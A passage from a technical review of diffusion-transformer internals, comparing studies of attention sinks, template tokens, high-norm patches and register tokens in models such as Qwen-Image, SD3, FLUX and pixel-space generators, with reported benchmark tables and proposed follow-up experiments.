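In the next experiment, Maohua Li and colleagues ran the two-step version of the model for only one step, starting from pure noise. They ran it once with the prompt "An apple" and once with "A banana", and copied the queries, keys and values of more and more attention heads from the banana run into the apple run.

The order in which heads were copied mattered a great deal. Starting with the heads in which image patches attend most to the prompt didn't turn the apple into a banana, and the picture drifted towards the default portrait. Starting with the heads in which they attend least produced a banana after about 18% of the model's 1,440 heads had been copied. The same experiment gave similar results in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo.

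So the heads that attend most to the word "apple" aren't the ones that matter most for drawing an apple. This doesn't show that the template tokens determine the object, because a head that pays little attention to the prompt may attend to the template or only to other image patches. The copied values also include those of the image patches, so information about the banana enters the apple run directly through them.

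About 270 heads were responsible for the change, and their depth made a difference:

| Blocks | Heads copied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 89 | clean change of object |
| 11–50 | 96 | almost no change |
| 51–60 | 85 | change of object, with distortion |

Maohua Li and colleagues conclude that the early blocks determine which object appears, the middle blocks preserve it and the late blocks refine it. The template tokens become strong sinks only around block 11, so they are more likely to help preserve the object than to choose it.

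### From the prompt to the image to the template

The template tokens could pick up the object from the prompt or from the image. To find out which, Maohua Li and colleagues masked the template tokens' attention to each source separately, first in block 1, then in blocks 1 and 2, and so on. The apple stayed when they masked attention to the prompt. Masking attention to the image had little effect when limited to block 1, but destroyed the apple when extended to block 2.

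This suggests the following route:

1. In block 1, the image patches attend to the prompt and take in information about an apple. The template tokens attend to the patches at the same moment, but find only noise.
2. In block 2, the patches contain information about the apple, and the template tokens collect it.
3. In later blocks, the patches attend to the template tokens and get the information back.

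In this account, the template tokens work as shared storage. A patch in one corner can get information about the rest of the picture by attending to five tokens instead of thousands of patches.

The evidence for this order of events comes from a single step that starts with pure noise. In normal use, Qwen-Image runs for 50 steps. After the first few steps, the patches already contain traces of an apple when they enter block 1, so the template tokens could collect the information one block earlier.

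The two masks also differ greatly in size. For "An apple", hiding the prompt removes two tokens that a template token could attend to, while hiding the image removes thousands and leaves only seven text tokens. The attention that normally goes to the image then goes to those seven. The template tokens might end up with such unusual values that they disrupt every patch that attends to them, even if they normally store nothing about apples. We can't use this mask to tell lost information apart from this kind of disruption.

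An experiment in the appendix avoids most of this problem by using values from a normal run. Maohua Li and colleagues again copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, but this time for one group of tokens instead of one group of heads. Copying them for the five template tokens in only some of the blocks changed the picture drastically, while copying them for the prompt tokens left the apple almost unchanged until it was done in nearly every block.

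This is better evidence that the template tokens carry information specific to the picture. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive values at the sinks act as constants. If Qwen-Image's template tokens worked the same way, the values from the banana run should have worked as well as the originals.

However, the apple never turned into a banana, and the picture only moved towards the default portrait, whichever group of text tokens Maohua Li and colleagues copied. They accept that the prompt tokens and especially the image patches also carry part of the object's identity. "Semantic register" is therefore too strong a name if it implies that the template tokens decide what appears in the picture. These tokens seem to help the network keep an object that the patches already represent.

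It is also possible that they store something other than the object, such as the layout. Copying template values from a run with the prompt "One apple" would test this. If the picture broke down again, the object couldn't be the reason, because both runs would have the same object.

### Pruning the heads that attend to the prompt

Since the heads that attend most to the prompt seem to matter least, Maohua Li and colleagues tried removing them to save computation. They ranked all 1,440 heads by the average attention that image patches give to the prompt and switched off the top K. They did this only in the last 80% of denoising steps, because the early steps settle the object. The saving is therefore

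0.8 × K / 1,440

of the operations in joint attention. With K = 360, that is 20%. The table shows the results for Qwen-Image-2512, an updated version of the model. HPSv3 is a newer human-preference score on a different scale from HPS-v2.

| Heads removed | Operations saved | GenEval | HPSv3 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.1 | 9.56 | – |
| 216 | 12.0% | 75.8 | 9.47 | 0.21 |
| 288 | 16.0% | 75.5 | 9.29 | 0.29 |
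| 360 | 20.0% | 74.7 | 8.76 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 22.2% | 74.0 | 8.44 | 0.40 |

Removing 360 heads lowers the GenEval score by only 1.4 points, but the preference score falls more noticeably. The whole model's computation falls by less than 20%, because the feed-forward layers still run in full.

GenEval was 75.5 after removing the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt, 69.6 after removing the 288 that attend most to the template, and 51.3 after removing 288 random heads. Maohua Li and colleagues take the first two scores as a sign that the template heads matter more than the prompt heads. The third score means that the template heads also matter much less than typical heads. Random removal probably does so much damage because it includes heads in which patches attend almost entirely to other patches. Switching off even a small share of those heads turned the picture into a mosaic of unrelated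 pieces.

The pruning also starts too late to test whether the prompt heads matter while the model is choosing the object. It only shows that the model mostly works without them afterwards.

One reason may be that the prompt tokens themselves lose information as they pass through the network. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) trained small classifiers to tell from a prompt token's vector whether the word was a noun, an adjective, a number, a spatial relation or something else. In SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX.1, accuracy fell steadily from block to block, most sharply for spatial relations. A head that attends to the prompt in a late block may therefore get little usable information from it.

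But late blocks can still use prompt information when it is available. When the same researchers added prompt vectors from an early block back into all the later ones, Qwen-Image's GenEval score rose from 0.876 to 0.893, and its position score rose from 0.755 to 0.803. The template tokens evidently don't preserve everything in the prompt. They may carry enough information about objects, such as "apple", but not about spatial relations, such as "to the left of".

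### Why Stable Diffusion 3 can lose its sinks

The results from SD3 and Qwen-Image may be compatible, because sinks could have different functions in the two models. SD3 uses CLIP and T5 instead of a chat model, so it has no template tokens, and nobody has identified which of its text tokens are sinks.

SD3 also gets information about the prompt from a summary vector fed to its AdaLN layers, and this vector still reaches those layers when a sink token is masked. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in FLUX.1. The description of Qwen-Image's architecture mentions no such vector, so its text tokens probably have to supply all the information about the prompt. SD3 may have spare storage as well, since *Padding Tone* found that padding tokens in SD3 and FLUX pick up information about the picture during denoising.

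The interventions also differ in size. Wu and Summa masked up to 50 tokens, but only in layer 12, and they never masked sinks in more than three of SD3's 24 layers, so the other layers could still use those tokens. In Qwen-Image, the masks and swaps covered all five template tokens at once, in one block after another. If several tokens store the same information, removing one of them would do little harm in either model.

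The two groups also cut attention in opposite directions. Wu and Summa stopped other tokens from attending to the sink, whereas Maohua Li and colleagues stopped the sink from attending to the image. The closest match to the SD3 experiment is pruning the 288 heads that attend most to the template, which lowered Qwen-Image's GenEval score by 6.5 points. But pruning is harsher than masking, and Li and colleagues found that it did several times as much damage in Z-Image.

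The difference in scoring explains less. CLIP-T can miss small mistakes, but generating a portrait instead of an apple would lower the score a lot, so masking can't have erased the object in many of SD3's images. For the masks and copied heads in Qwen-Image, Maohua Li and colleagues show sample pictures from only a few pairs of prompts and give no success rates.

Comparing the models directly would require running the same experiment on both. Researchers could replace the sinks' keys and values in every block with averages over many prompts and count how often the right object appears. This would keep the sinks in place and the attention weights close to normal, while removing anything specific to the picture. If the apple disappeared from Qwen-Image's pictures but not from SD3's, that would show that the sinks have different functions in the two models.

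## Do image patches in diffusion transformers become high-norm tokens?

In vision transformers such as DINOv2, a few background patches become high-norm tokens. Two papers from May 2026 looked for such tokens in image generators and reached opposite conclusions. Starodubcev and colleagues found that all the patches in their models had nearly the same norm. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, found patches with much higher norms than their neighbours. The two papers studied different models, which explains only part of the disagreement. Both contain evidence that a patch's norm can be high halfway through a network and fall before the end.

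### Uniform norms in pixel and latent models

Starodubcev and colleagues trained generators on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Their main models are pixel generators called pDiT, which divide each picture into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They come in three sizes, with 131, 459 and 953 million parameters.

For comparison, they trained two kinds of generator on compressed images. SiT uses an ordinary autoencoder, while RAE (representation autoencoder) uses a pretrained vision model, here one based on DINOv2. RAE's generator learns to produce the vision model's features, which a separate decoder turns into a picture.

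They then plotted the norm of every patch in every layer. The norms were nearly uniform across patches, whatever the model size and whether the generator worked on pixels, compressed images or DINOv2 features. The main plots use an input halfway between image and noise, and another set covers several noise levels. Patches in the pixel models had higher norms than those in the other two kinds, but no individual patch stood out. The generators' attention maps also lacked the bright background specks seen in vision transformers.

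### Does the loss rule out high-norm patches?

Starodubcev and colleagues attribute the uniform norms to the training loss. Training penalises the error at every patch, so a diffusion transformer can't repurpose a plain background patch as an image classifier can. Text tokens and register tokens don't count towards the loss, and some of them develop high norms, as this explanation predicts.

A high norm at the output would distort a patch's prediction. Suppose a patch's vector gains an extra component 20 times as long as everything else in it. The original diffusion transformer normalises each patch before the final linear layer, which would shrink the patch's ordinary channels by a factor of about 20. That layer uses the same weights for every patch, so the part of the prediction that depends on those channels would also shrink to about a twentieth of its usual size.

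But the example applies only to the end of the network, because a later block can cancel a large value before it reaches the final layer. The loss therefore favors removing high norms before the output, but it doesn't prevent them in the middle layers.

The comparison with registers is also imperfect, because registers and patches differ in more than whether the loss applies to them. A register starts from the same learned vector for every picture and receives no part of the noisy image. A cleaner test would exempt one patch, such as a corner patch, from the loss throughout training. If that patch's norm rose while the others stayed level, the loss would be the likely cause of the difference.

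### High-norm patches in generators trained on SigLIP2 features

Wu and colleagues also studied RAE generators, but mainly with SigLIP2-B, a vision model trained to match images with text. It turns each image into a grid of 16 × 16 tokens with 768 numbers each. The researchers counted a token as an outlier if its norm was more than twice the median.

High-norm patches were concentrated in the middle layers of the generator. The effect was strongest when the input was nearly clean and weakened as the noise increased. According to smallAI's *DSR*, the notes that accompany one of the trained networks, the longest patch vector reaches about 20 times the median length in roughly blocks 14 to 24 of 28. The high-norm patches are at the same positions in different pictures.

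Different definitions of an outlier don't explain the disagreement between the two papers, because a 20-fold difference would be obvious in any plot. The number of values to predict for each patch doesn't explain it either, since it is 768 in both pDiT (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) and the SigLIP2 generator.

### Inherited from the encoder?

The simplest explanation for the papers' conflicting findings is SigLIP2. Wu and colleagues found severe high-norm tokens in its last few layers, worst in the second-last layer and somewhat milder in the final output. The generator has to learn to reproduce SigLIP2's output features, including any outliers, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it then amplifies the outliers.

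The effect of noise fits this account, since the generator can detect tokens with unusual features in a nearly clean input but not under heavy noise. Inheritance could also weaken the constraint from the loss. If SigLIP2 produces nearly the same vector at an outlier patch for every image, the generator needs little computation there and can use the token for other purposes. Nobody has tested this second idea.

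Starodubcev and colleagues used DINOv2 features for their RAE models, but that alone does not settle the question. When Wu and colleagues trained generators on features from DINOv2-B, the outcome depended on whether the encoder had registers. The table summarises the norm maps from their experiments.

| Encoder | Registers in the generator | Patches in the generator |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B without registers | no | some with high norms |
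| DINOv2-B with trained registers | no | high norms suppressed |
| SigLIP2-B as released | no | some with high norms |
| SigLIP2-B with a test-time register | no | high norms persist in middle layers |
| SigLIP2-B with a test-time register | yes | high norms largely gone |

The DINOv2 maps and the main plots by Starodubcev and colleagues both use an input halfway between image and noise, so the noise level can't explain the difference. Starodubcev and colleagues don't say whether their encoder had registers. If it did, the two papers' DINOv2 results agree; otherwise, something else must explain the uniform norms. The cause could be the generator's design, since their RAE models used a modified transformer and most of those in the other paper used a plain one.

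The fourth row is harder to explain by inheritance. SigLIP2 has no trained registers, so Wu and colleagues used a method from *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025), which traced the high norms in several vision models to a small set of neurons. The method moves the activity of those neurons into an extra token without retraining. It greatly reduced the outliers in SigLIP2's features, but the generator trained on the repaired features still developed high-norm patches in its middle layers.

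This is the best evidence that a generator can produce high-norm patches by itself, but it isn't conclusive, because the repair may have left some outliers in the encoder. Wu and colleagues found two separate groups of outliers in a larger version of the encoder, SigLIP2-So400. A single repair removed only one group, so they had to repeat it to suppress both. Any outliers left in the smaller encoder could have triggered the ones in the generator.

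Three other observations don't fit simple inheritance:

- The encoder's outliers are in both the generator's input and its target, so you would expect high norms near the first and last blocks. The generator's high norms are concentrated in between.
- The plain background where Darcet and colleagues found most high-norm tokens is in a different place in each picture. In the SigLIP2 generator, high-norm patches stay at fixed positions. Inheritance would require SigLIP2's own outliers to stay in place too.
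- Only about 0.1% of SigLIP2's tokens exceeded a norm of 100, the threshold that Wu and colleagues used in another experiment. With 256 tokens per picture, that is one token in every four pictures. If the same few positions have high norms in every generated picture, tokens this extreme are too rare to match them one for one, although milder outliers might.

Comparing which patches have high norms in the generator and in the encoder, image by image, would show how much the generator inherits from the encoder. The data should be easy to collect because the trained generator is public.

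Wu and colleagues also argue that outliers arise within diffusion transformers more generally. Their evidence is that adding registers improved FID in pixel and latent models as well as in RAE models. But Starodubcev and colleagues found that registers also improved pixel models whose patches had uniform norms, so an improvement is only weak evidence of high-norm patches.

### Leaving outliers out of the loss

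Extreme tokens could harm training simply by producing very large errors, which would draw the network's effort away from the other patches. To test this, Wu and colleagues removed the tokens with the longest feature vectors from the loss:

mᵢ = 1 if ‖zᵢ‖ ≤ 100, otherwise 0

loss = Σᵢ mᵢ · ‖v̂ᵢ − vᵢ‖² / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here zᵢ is the clean SigLIP2 feature vector of token i, vᵢ is the direction from noise to image that the generator should predict, and v̂ᵢ is its prediction. The rule left out 0.1% of the tokens. FID got slightly worse, rising from 5.89 to 6.06. Inception Score, another measure of image quality, fell from 156.5 to 152.7 (higher is better). Recall didn't change, and neither did precision, which measures how realistic the images are.

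A few enormous errors probably weren't the main problem, since leaving them out didn't help. The result is weaker evidence that leaving them out does harm, because Wu and colleagues don't report how much FID varies between training runs. The experiment was also unlikely to have a large effect in either direction. Even if the omitted tokens had ten times the average error, they would have made up only about 1% of the total loss.

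The omitted tokens still took part in attention, so the experiment didn't hide them from the network. The abstract nevertheless describes this as masking high-norm tokens, and Su and colleagues repeat that description in their survey. When making a picture, the generator still had to produce features at the omitted tokens' positions without having been trained to do so, which could account for a slight loss of quality.

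The experiment also provides little evidence about the high-norm patches inside the generator. Wu and colleagues omitted tokens from the loss based on the norm of the encoder's features, so a patch with ordinary encoder features would have stayed in the loss even if its norm in the generator grew to 20 times the median in block 18. They don't report whether the generator's high-norm patches became more or less common after the change.

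It also does not test the loss constraint that Starodubcev and colleagues propose. It exempted some tokens from the loss, but on average only one token per four pictures, and a different token depending on the picture. A network would be unlikely to learn to use such a token for extreme values.

Wu and colleagues conclude that outliers are a symptom of damaged local information, which leaving a token out of the loss can't restore. This is plausible for the encoder, because Darcet and colleagues showed that high-norm tokens in DINOv2 retain little information about their own patch. It remains a hypothesis for the generator. A direct test would be to train linear models to recover a patch's content from its vector in block 18, separately for high-norm and ordinary patches.

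### Temporary outliers in large text-to-image models

Some large text-to-image models have high-norm image patches, and others don't. Starodubcev and colleagues found fairly uniform patch norms in SD3.5, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, and measured two other pretrained models in an appendix. In FLUX, several image patches had high norms, though not as high as those of the outlying text tokens. In PixArt-α, a single patch had a high norm, in block 16. In both models, the high norms disappeared in later layers.

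Starodubcev and colleagues take the disappearance as support for their explanation, since a patch can't keep a high norm and still produce the right output. It supports the version in which the loss acts on the end of the network, but it also means their general statement that diffusion transformers have no high-norm patches is too strong. The high norms appear midway and then vanish, much like those Wu and colleagues found in the SigLIP2 generator. FLUX and PixArt-α don't generate the features of a pretrained vision model, so the high norms in their patches can't have come from one.

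PixArt-α's image patches might develop high norms because there are no other tokens to hold extreme values. The model takes in the prompt through cross-attention, so its sequence contains only image patches. This doesn't explain FLUX, which has 512 text tokens but still develops high norms in some patches. Sharing weights between text and image tokens isn't enough to cause high-norm patches. FLUX shares weights in its later blocks, but Z-Image also processes both types of token in a single stream, and its patches have uniform norms.

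*Diffusion Transformers Use Sink Registers* (2026), a workshop paper by Amna Jamal and colleagues, reported similar tokens in FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and in PixArt-Σ, the successor to PixArt-α. Su and colleagues describe them as high-norm tokens in the central layers that attract a lot of attention and contain information about the whole scene. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* places them in the image stream and calls them passive. According to Su and colleagues, removing them had little effect on image quality, so the network either doesn't use the scene information in them or also has it elsewhere.

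The model families and the depth match those in the appendix by Starodubcev and colleagues, so both groups probably saw the same phenomenon. It is less clear how these tokens relate to the corner patches that Li and colleagues identified as attention sinks, because they measured attention and not norms. In FLUX.1, the bottom-left patch might be one of the high-norm tokens. In Z-Image, attention peaks at the top-left patch even though the image patches have fairly uniform norms, so a patch in this model seems able to attract unusual attention without a high norm.

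## Do register tokens improve diffusion transformers, and why?

Registers improve generators that work directly on pixels, even when there are no high-norm patches to remove. They help less in generators that work on compressed images, and two studies report conflicting results for generators that produce the features of a vision model. Some registers seem to hold information about the whole picture, while others take on very large norms.

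### How a register works

In a generator, registers usually join the patch tokens partway through the network:

1. The first few blocks process the patches alone.
2. Before a chosen block, the program adds the registers to the sequence.
3. In the remaining blocks, patches and registers attend to one another and pass through the same weights.
4. After the last block, the program throws the registers away and turns only the patches into a prediction.

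The loss doesn't include the registers' outputs, so nothing specifies what registers should contain. Training still shapes them, because the patches attend to them and their content affects the patches' predictions.

### Gains in pixel generators

Starodubcev and colleagues trained their pixel generators with and without registers. The table gives the FID after a number of epochs (passes through the training images). In the last column, the extra tokens also carry the class label.

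| Model | Epochs | No registers | Registers | Class tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 200 | 7.39 | 5.30 | 4.71 |
| Base | 600 | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Large | 600 | 2.80 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Huge | 600 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 1.90 |
| Huge, 512 × 512 pixels | 600 | 2.68 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| PixelDiT-XL | 80 | 2.74 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| PixelDiT-XL | 120 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

Registers lowered FID in every row, but the gain shrank as training went on. In the base model, it fell from 2.09 at epoch 200 to 1.00 at epoch 600. In PixelDiT, a more elaborate pixel generator, it fell from 0.50 to 0.13 in 40 epochs. So part of the benefit is faster learning, and the abstract of the conference version by Starodubcev and colleagues lists convergence alongside quality.

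### When to add them, and how many

The starting block matters more than the number of registers. Starodubcev and colleagues tried several settings in the base model, which has 12 blocks numbered from 0, and measured FID after 120 epochs.

| Registers | Present in blocks | FID |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 11.1 |
| 32 | 0–11 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 0–4 | 12.3 |
| 32 | 4–11 | 6.45 |
| 32 | 4–9 | 6.65 |
| 16 | 4–11 | 6.80 |
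| 4 | 4–11 | 8.37 |
| 4 | 0–11 | 10.4 |

With 32 registers added at the first block, the model did slightly worse than with none. This result also rules out extra computation as the explanation for the gains. The registers make the 256-patch sequence an eighth longer, and running them through all 12 blocks takes more computation than running them through eight.

Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that the early blocks do not yet encode what the image shows, so registers added there collect useless information and pass it on. In their tests, many registers added at block 0 had ordinary norms but contained little information about the image's class. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that these registers cause the harm. Hiding them from the patches until block 4 would be a good way to test whether they do.

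Wu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in a 28-block generator trained on SigLIP2 features. Its FID was 5.89 without registers. Adding 36 registers lowered it to 5.54 when they started at block 0, 5.33 at block 8, 5.49 at block 16 and 5.68 at block 24. Starting at block 0 therefore helped, but less than starting at block 8. Four registers from block 8 gave 5.47, which is three-quarters of the best gain for about 1% more computation instead of 10%. A hundred registers gave 5.58, and a single one gave 6.16, worse than none. It is hard to see why one register would do harm, so that result may mostly reflect variation in FID between training runs.

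### Do registers help outside pixel space?

Starodubcev and colleagues repeated the comparison with their SiT and RAE generators.

| What the model generates | Transformer | No registers | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | pDiT, base | 7.39 | 5.30 |
| Pixels | pDiT, huge | 3.52 | 2.69 |
| Compressed image | SiT, base | 10.40 | 9.40 |
| Compressed image | SiT, large | 2.53 | 2.38 |
| Compressed image | pDiT, base | 7.20 | 7.17 |
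| DINOv2 features | RAE's own, base | 6.58 | 7.48 |
| DINOv2 features | RAE's own, large | 3.91 | 4.44 |
| DINOv2 features | pDiT, base | 9.40 | 10.12 |

Even with the same pDiT transformer in every case, registers help a great deal with pixels, make almost no difference with compressed images, and hurt performance with DINOv2 features. The transformer's design therefore can't be the main reason for the pattern.

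Wu and colleagues got an improvement in every setting they tried, including RAE.

| What the model generates | No registers | 36 registers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (JiT-H) | 30.34 | 23.14 |
| Compressed image (SiT-XL) | 16.05 | 14.47 |
| SigLIP2 features | 5.89 | 5.33 |
| SigLIP2 features, repaired encoder | 4.63 | 4.58 |
| DINOv2 features, encoder with registers | 4.11 | 3.92 |

The two papers agree about pixels and broadly agree about compressed images. They disagree about vision-model features, but less than it first appears. Only the last row uses DINOv2, as Starodubcev and colleagues did, and its FID gain is 0.19 over a baseline of 4.11. Elsewhere, the paper that reports this gain lists an FID of 3.95 for what appears to be the same baseline, which would reduce the gain to 0.03.

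The gain with the repaired encoder is also doubtful, because FID improved by 0.05 but Inception Score fell from 177.2 to 166.0. The gain of 0.56 with the ordinary SigLIP2 features is more convincing, because six of the seven register settings Wu and colleagues tried in that model beat the baseline.

So the real question is why registers do harm in one DINOv2 generator and little or nothing in another. Several differences could matter:

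- **Encoder.** The SigLIP2 generator has high-norm patches, which registers largely remove. If the DINOv2 generator has none, registers have less to fix.
- **Transformer.** Wu and colleagues mostly used a plain transformer. When they switched to RAE's modified one, the combined gain from registers in the encoder and the generator fell from 1.31 to 0.18, so that design seems to leave less room for improvement. It can't explain the harm, though, because pDiT also got worse.
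- **Training.** Both groups trained their large RAE models for 80 epochs, but Starodubcev and colleagues used batches of 256 images. That works out at about 400,000 updates, compared with 100,000 for Wu and colleagues. They describe this change only for the largest RAE model, so it may not apply to the base one.
- **Baseline.** The unmodified models had different scores to start with, from 3.91 to 9.40 with DINOv2 features, so the same change in FID doesn't mean the same thing in each.

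Neither group reports repeated training runs. However, FID rose by 0.53 to 0.90 in three separate comparisons, which is more than the unexplained gap between Wu and colleagues' two baselines, so registers probably do harm in that setup. Training the SigLIP2 generator with Starodubcev and colleagues' code would show whether the encoder explains the two groups' different results.

A third group, Liesen, Jackson and colleagues (2026), used registers for another purpose. In *MoDDiT*, they added 16 registers to a generator of compressed images that learns which patches should get more computation, because the registers made the model's choice of patches follow the picture's content more closely. They don't report how the registers affected image quality.

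### Repairing the encoder

In an RAE generator, registers can also go into the vision model, and this made a bigger difference for SigLIP2. When Wu and colleagues trained a generator on the features SigLIP2 produces after the test-time repair, FID fell from 5.89 to 4.63, more than twice the gain from registers in the generator.

The larger encoder SigLIP2-So400 benefited less. Repairing one group of outliers reduced FID from 7.04 to 6.66, and a second repair for the other group reduced it to 6.48. Wu and colleagues also compared two released versions of DINOv2, and FID was 3.95 with the version trained with registers and 4.16 with the version trained without them.

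We can't learn much from these results about registers inside a generator, because changing the encoder changes what the generator has to learn. Features with fewer extreme tokens may simply be easier to produce.

The decoder, which turns the features back into pixels, also has a large effect. Wu and colleagues retrained it on the repaired features with three settings. Each retrained decoder reconstructed real images better, but the FID of generated images worsened from 4.58 to between 5.28 and 6.00. They describe the retrained decoders as comparable to the original, but this increase in FID is larger than the improvement from registers in the generator.

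They also used both kinds of register in a text-to-image model with a 2.4-billion-parameter generator. GenEval rose from 42.6 to 46.6 and DPG-Bench from 74.3 to 75.4. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds, but the ImageNet results suggest that most of the gain came from repairing the encoder.

Test-time registers can also supply information to a generator directly. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) describes how to turn them into a few reusable tokens for a generator that builds images from short token sequences. It reports better images that match the prompt more closely, without retraining the vision model or the decoder.

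### Why registers help when there is nothing to absorb

Some registers in Starodubcev and colleagues' pixel generators had high norms. These can't have come from outlier patches, since the generators had none. But adding registers did lower the norms of nearly all the patches, whereas in DINOv2 it didn't consistently lower the norms of ordinary patches.

Starodubcev and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each register after the fifth block to find out what the registers contained. Accuracy was about 0.9 for the best registers, 0.4 for others and 0.02 for the worst. The registers with the highest norms were the least informative. The informative ones attended to recognisable parts of the picture, such as a bird, its beak, the branch or the jungle behind it.

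Unless the researchers switched off the class label, which these generators receive through AdaLN, the classifier's accuracy of 0.9 may come from recovering that label. The registers join at block 4, so they had been in the network for only a block or two. If the test covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 0.9 would match the best dedicated classifiers, which is hard to believe without the label. The contrast between registers is still informative, because they all receive the same label.

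Registers also make the patches' hidden states smoother across the image. Starodubcev and colleagues measured this with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring patches. Registers lowered total variation when the image was noisy but made little difference when the image was nearly clean. The model settles the main content of the picture during the noisy steps, so smoother features there could plausibly lead to better images.

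Total variation falls in proportion to vector length, even if the pattern stays the same. Registers shorten the patch vectors, so part of the drop may come from that. But a second measure, based on how the correlation between patches changes with distance, showed the same improvement at noisy steps. Correlation doesn't depend on vector length, so the smoothing is probably real.

This would also explain why pixel generators gain most. Without registers, their patches had higher norms and much rougher features than those of the other generators. The other generators work on the output of an autoencoder or a vision model, which has already removed much of the fine detail, so their transformers have less of it to handle.

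If registers help by making features more orderly, they should help less when training already does this through representation alignment, which pushes a generator's internal features towards those of a pretrained vision model. Starodubcev and colleagues' results fit this prediction. After 600 epochs, registers lowered the base model's FID by 1.00 in ordinary training but by only 0.18 with alignment, from 3.56 to 3.38. The gain could also have shrunk because the aligned model was better to start with.

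None of this shows which registers matter, and Starodubcev and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a full explanation. To test this, one could replace only the high-norm registers in a trained generator with their averages over many images, and then, separately, only the informative ones. If the high-norm registers act as constants, as the registers in DINOv2 seem to, the first replacement shouldn't make the generated images worse.

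### Class tokens work like registers

Some recent generators already contain something like registers. JiT, the pixel generator on which pDiT is based, adds 32 copies of the class label's vector to the sequence partway through the network. These class tokens were meant to give the model more information about the class, but Starodubcev and colleagues found that, as with registers, some develop high norms and others carry broad information about the picture.

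The label adds little, as the first table of this section shows. After 600 epochs, plain registers achieve 92% of the class tokens' improvement in the base model, all of it in the large model and 73% in the huge model.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest a larger role for the label in pixel space. In their JiT-H, registers lowered FID from 30.34 to 23.14, about half the improvement from class tokens, which lowered it to 15.51. These results may differ from Starodubcev and colleagues' because the latter used classifier-free guidance, which already strengthens the label's influence. The FID values around 30 suggest that Wu and colleagues measured a briefly trained model without guidance, where extra class information can help more. For compressed images, the two kinds of token were about equal (14.47 for registers and 14.31 for class tokens). With SigLIP2 features, registers did better (5.33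 compared with 5.79).

Text tokens may already serve as registers in text-to-image models, as *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* proposes for Qwen-Image. If so, these models could benefit less from added registers.

### Register Guidance

Starodubcev and colleagues also generated images with and without the extra tokens, leaving out the class label. The content stayed much the same, but with the tokens the objects were more coherent. They turned this difference into a sampling method called Register Guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with registers, v_r, and one without, v_nr, and the program exaggerates the difference:

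guided prediction = v_nr + w · (v_r − v_nr)

With w = 1 this is the normal prediction. To combine it with classifier-free guidance, the program also needs v_u, a prediction with registers but no class label:

v_u + λ · (v_r − v_u) + w · (v_r − v_nr)

This takes three runs of the network per step instead of two. Detail Guidance uses the same idea, steering away from a copy of the network with its massive channels zeroed. Starodubcev and colleagues expect Register Guidance to have a larger effect on structure, but they don't compare the two methods in the same model.

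The network must be able to work without its registers. Two separately trained models caused visible artefacts when w was large, so Starodubcev and colleagues trained a single model and randomly left out the registers, 3% of the time in the best setting. They used JiT's class tokens as the registers. The table gives FID after 600 epochs.

| Model | Classifier-free guidance | Register Guidance | Both |
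|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B, 256 pixels | 3.71 | 3.46 | 3.32 |
| JiT-L, 256 pixels | 2.47 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| JiT-B, 512 pixels | 4.12 | 4.01 | 3.69 |
| JiT-L, 512 pixels | 2.69 | 2.47 | 2.41 |

The method also works on a finished model after 50 more epochs of training. For the base version of JiT, this lowered FID from the published 3.66 to 2.96. For the huge version, FID improved only slightly, from 1.86 to 1.80, and Inception Score worsened from 303 to 270.

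Because these registers carry the class label, the guidance might work partly by strengthening the label, but a video experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Zhou, Geng and Guo (2026), in *JVT*, trained a pixel-space video generator with plain registers and with registers that carried the label, the noise level or both. They measured FVD, the video counterpart of FID, on UCF-101, a dataset of clips of 101 kinds of human action. With Register Guidance, the plain registers scored best, at 129.2.

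Registers were less useful in video without Register Guidance. With the default 50 sampling steps, FVD was 136.5 without registers and 137.9 with them. With 100 steps, it was 145.2 without registers and 135.1 with them, so plain registers did help at that setting. The 100-step runs needed more computation than Register Guidance and still scored worse, so the extra run of the network can't explain the improvement from Register Guidance.

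The guidance helped only on UCF-101. This table compares a model without registers to one with registers and Register Guidance.

| Videos | No registers | Register Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, with class label | 136.5 | 129.2 |
| UCF-101, no label | 413.5 | 215.9 |
| Faces | 32.86 | 31.80 |
| Time-lapse skies | 46.58 | 47.80 |
| Tai chi | 119.1 | 124.3 |

The biggest gain came from the UCF-101 model without a label, which can't use classifier-free guidance, so Register Guidance is the only guidance it has. Patches attended strongly to the registers in the UCF-101 model and noticeably less in the other three models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that registers matter more when the videos are varied, which is a reasonable guess, but four video datasets aren't enough to confirm it.

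Zhou and colleagues never left out the registers during training, and the guidance still worked. When JiT was also trained without ever leaving them out, guidance failed badly, with an FID of 13.13. Starodubcev and colleagues kept the guidance scale w fixed in that comparison, and a lower value might have suited a model that had never run without its registers. JiT may also depend more on its extra tokens because they carry the label.

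Registers weren't a good substitute for AdaLN. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the class label only through registers, FVD was 156.3, compared with 140.6 when they supplied it only through AdaLN.

### Adding a register to FLUX.1

All these generators were trained with registers. In October 2026, Li and colleagues added one to FLUX.1, which had already been trained. They placed a single learnable token among the image tokens and trained only that token. The GenEval score rose from 67.14 to 68.85 and the DPG-Bench score from 83.67 to 84.01.

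Adding the register hardly changed the existing sinks. The token at text position 7 was the top sink in 12.95% of heads before and 12.44% after, and the bottom-left patch fell from 3.04% to 2.72%. The new register was the top sink in 0.53% of heads, or about seven of FLUX.1's 1,368.

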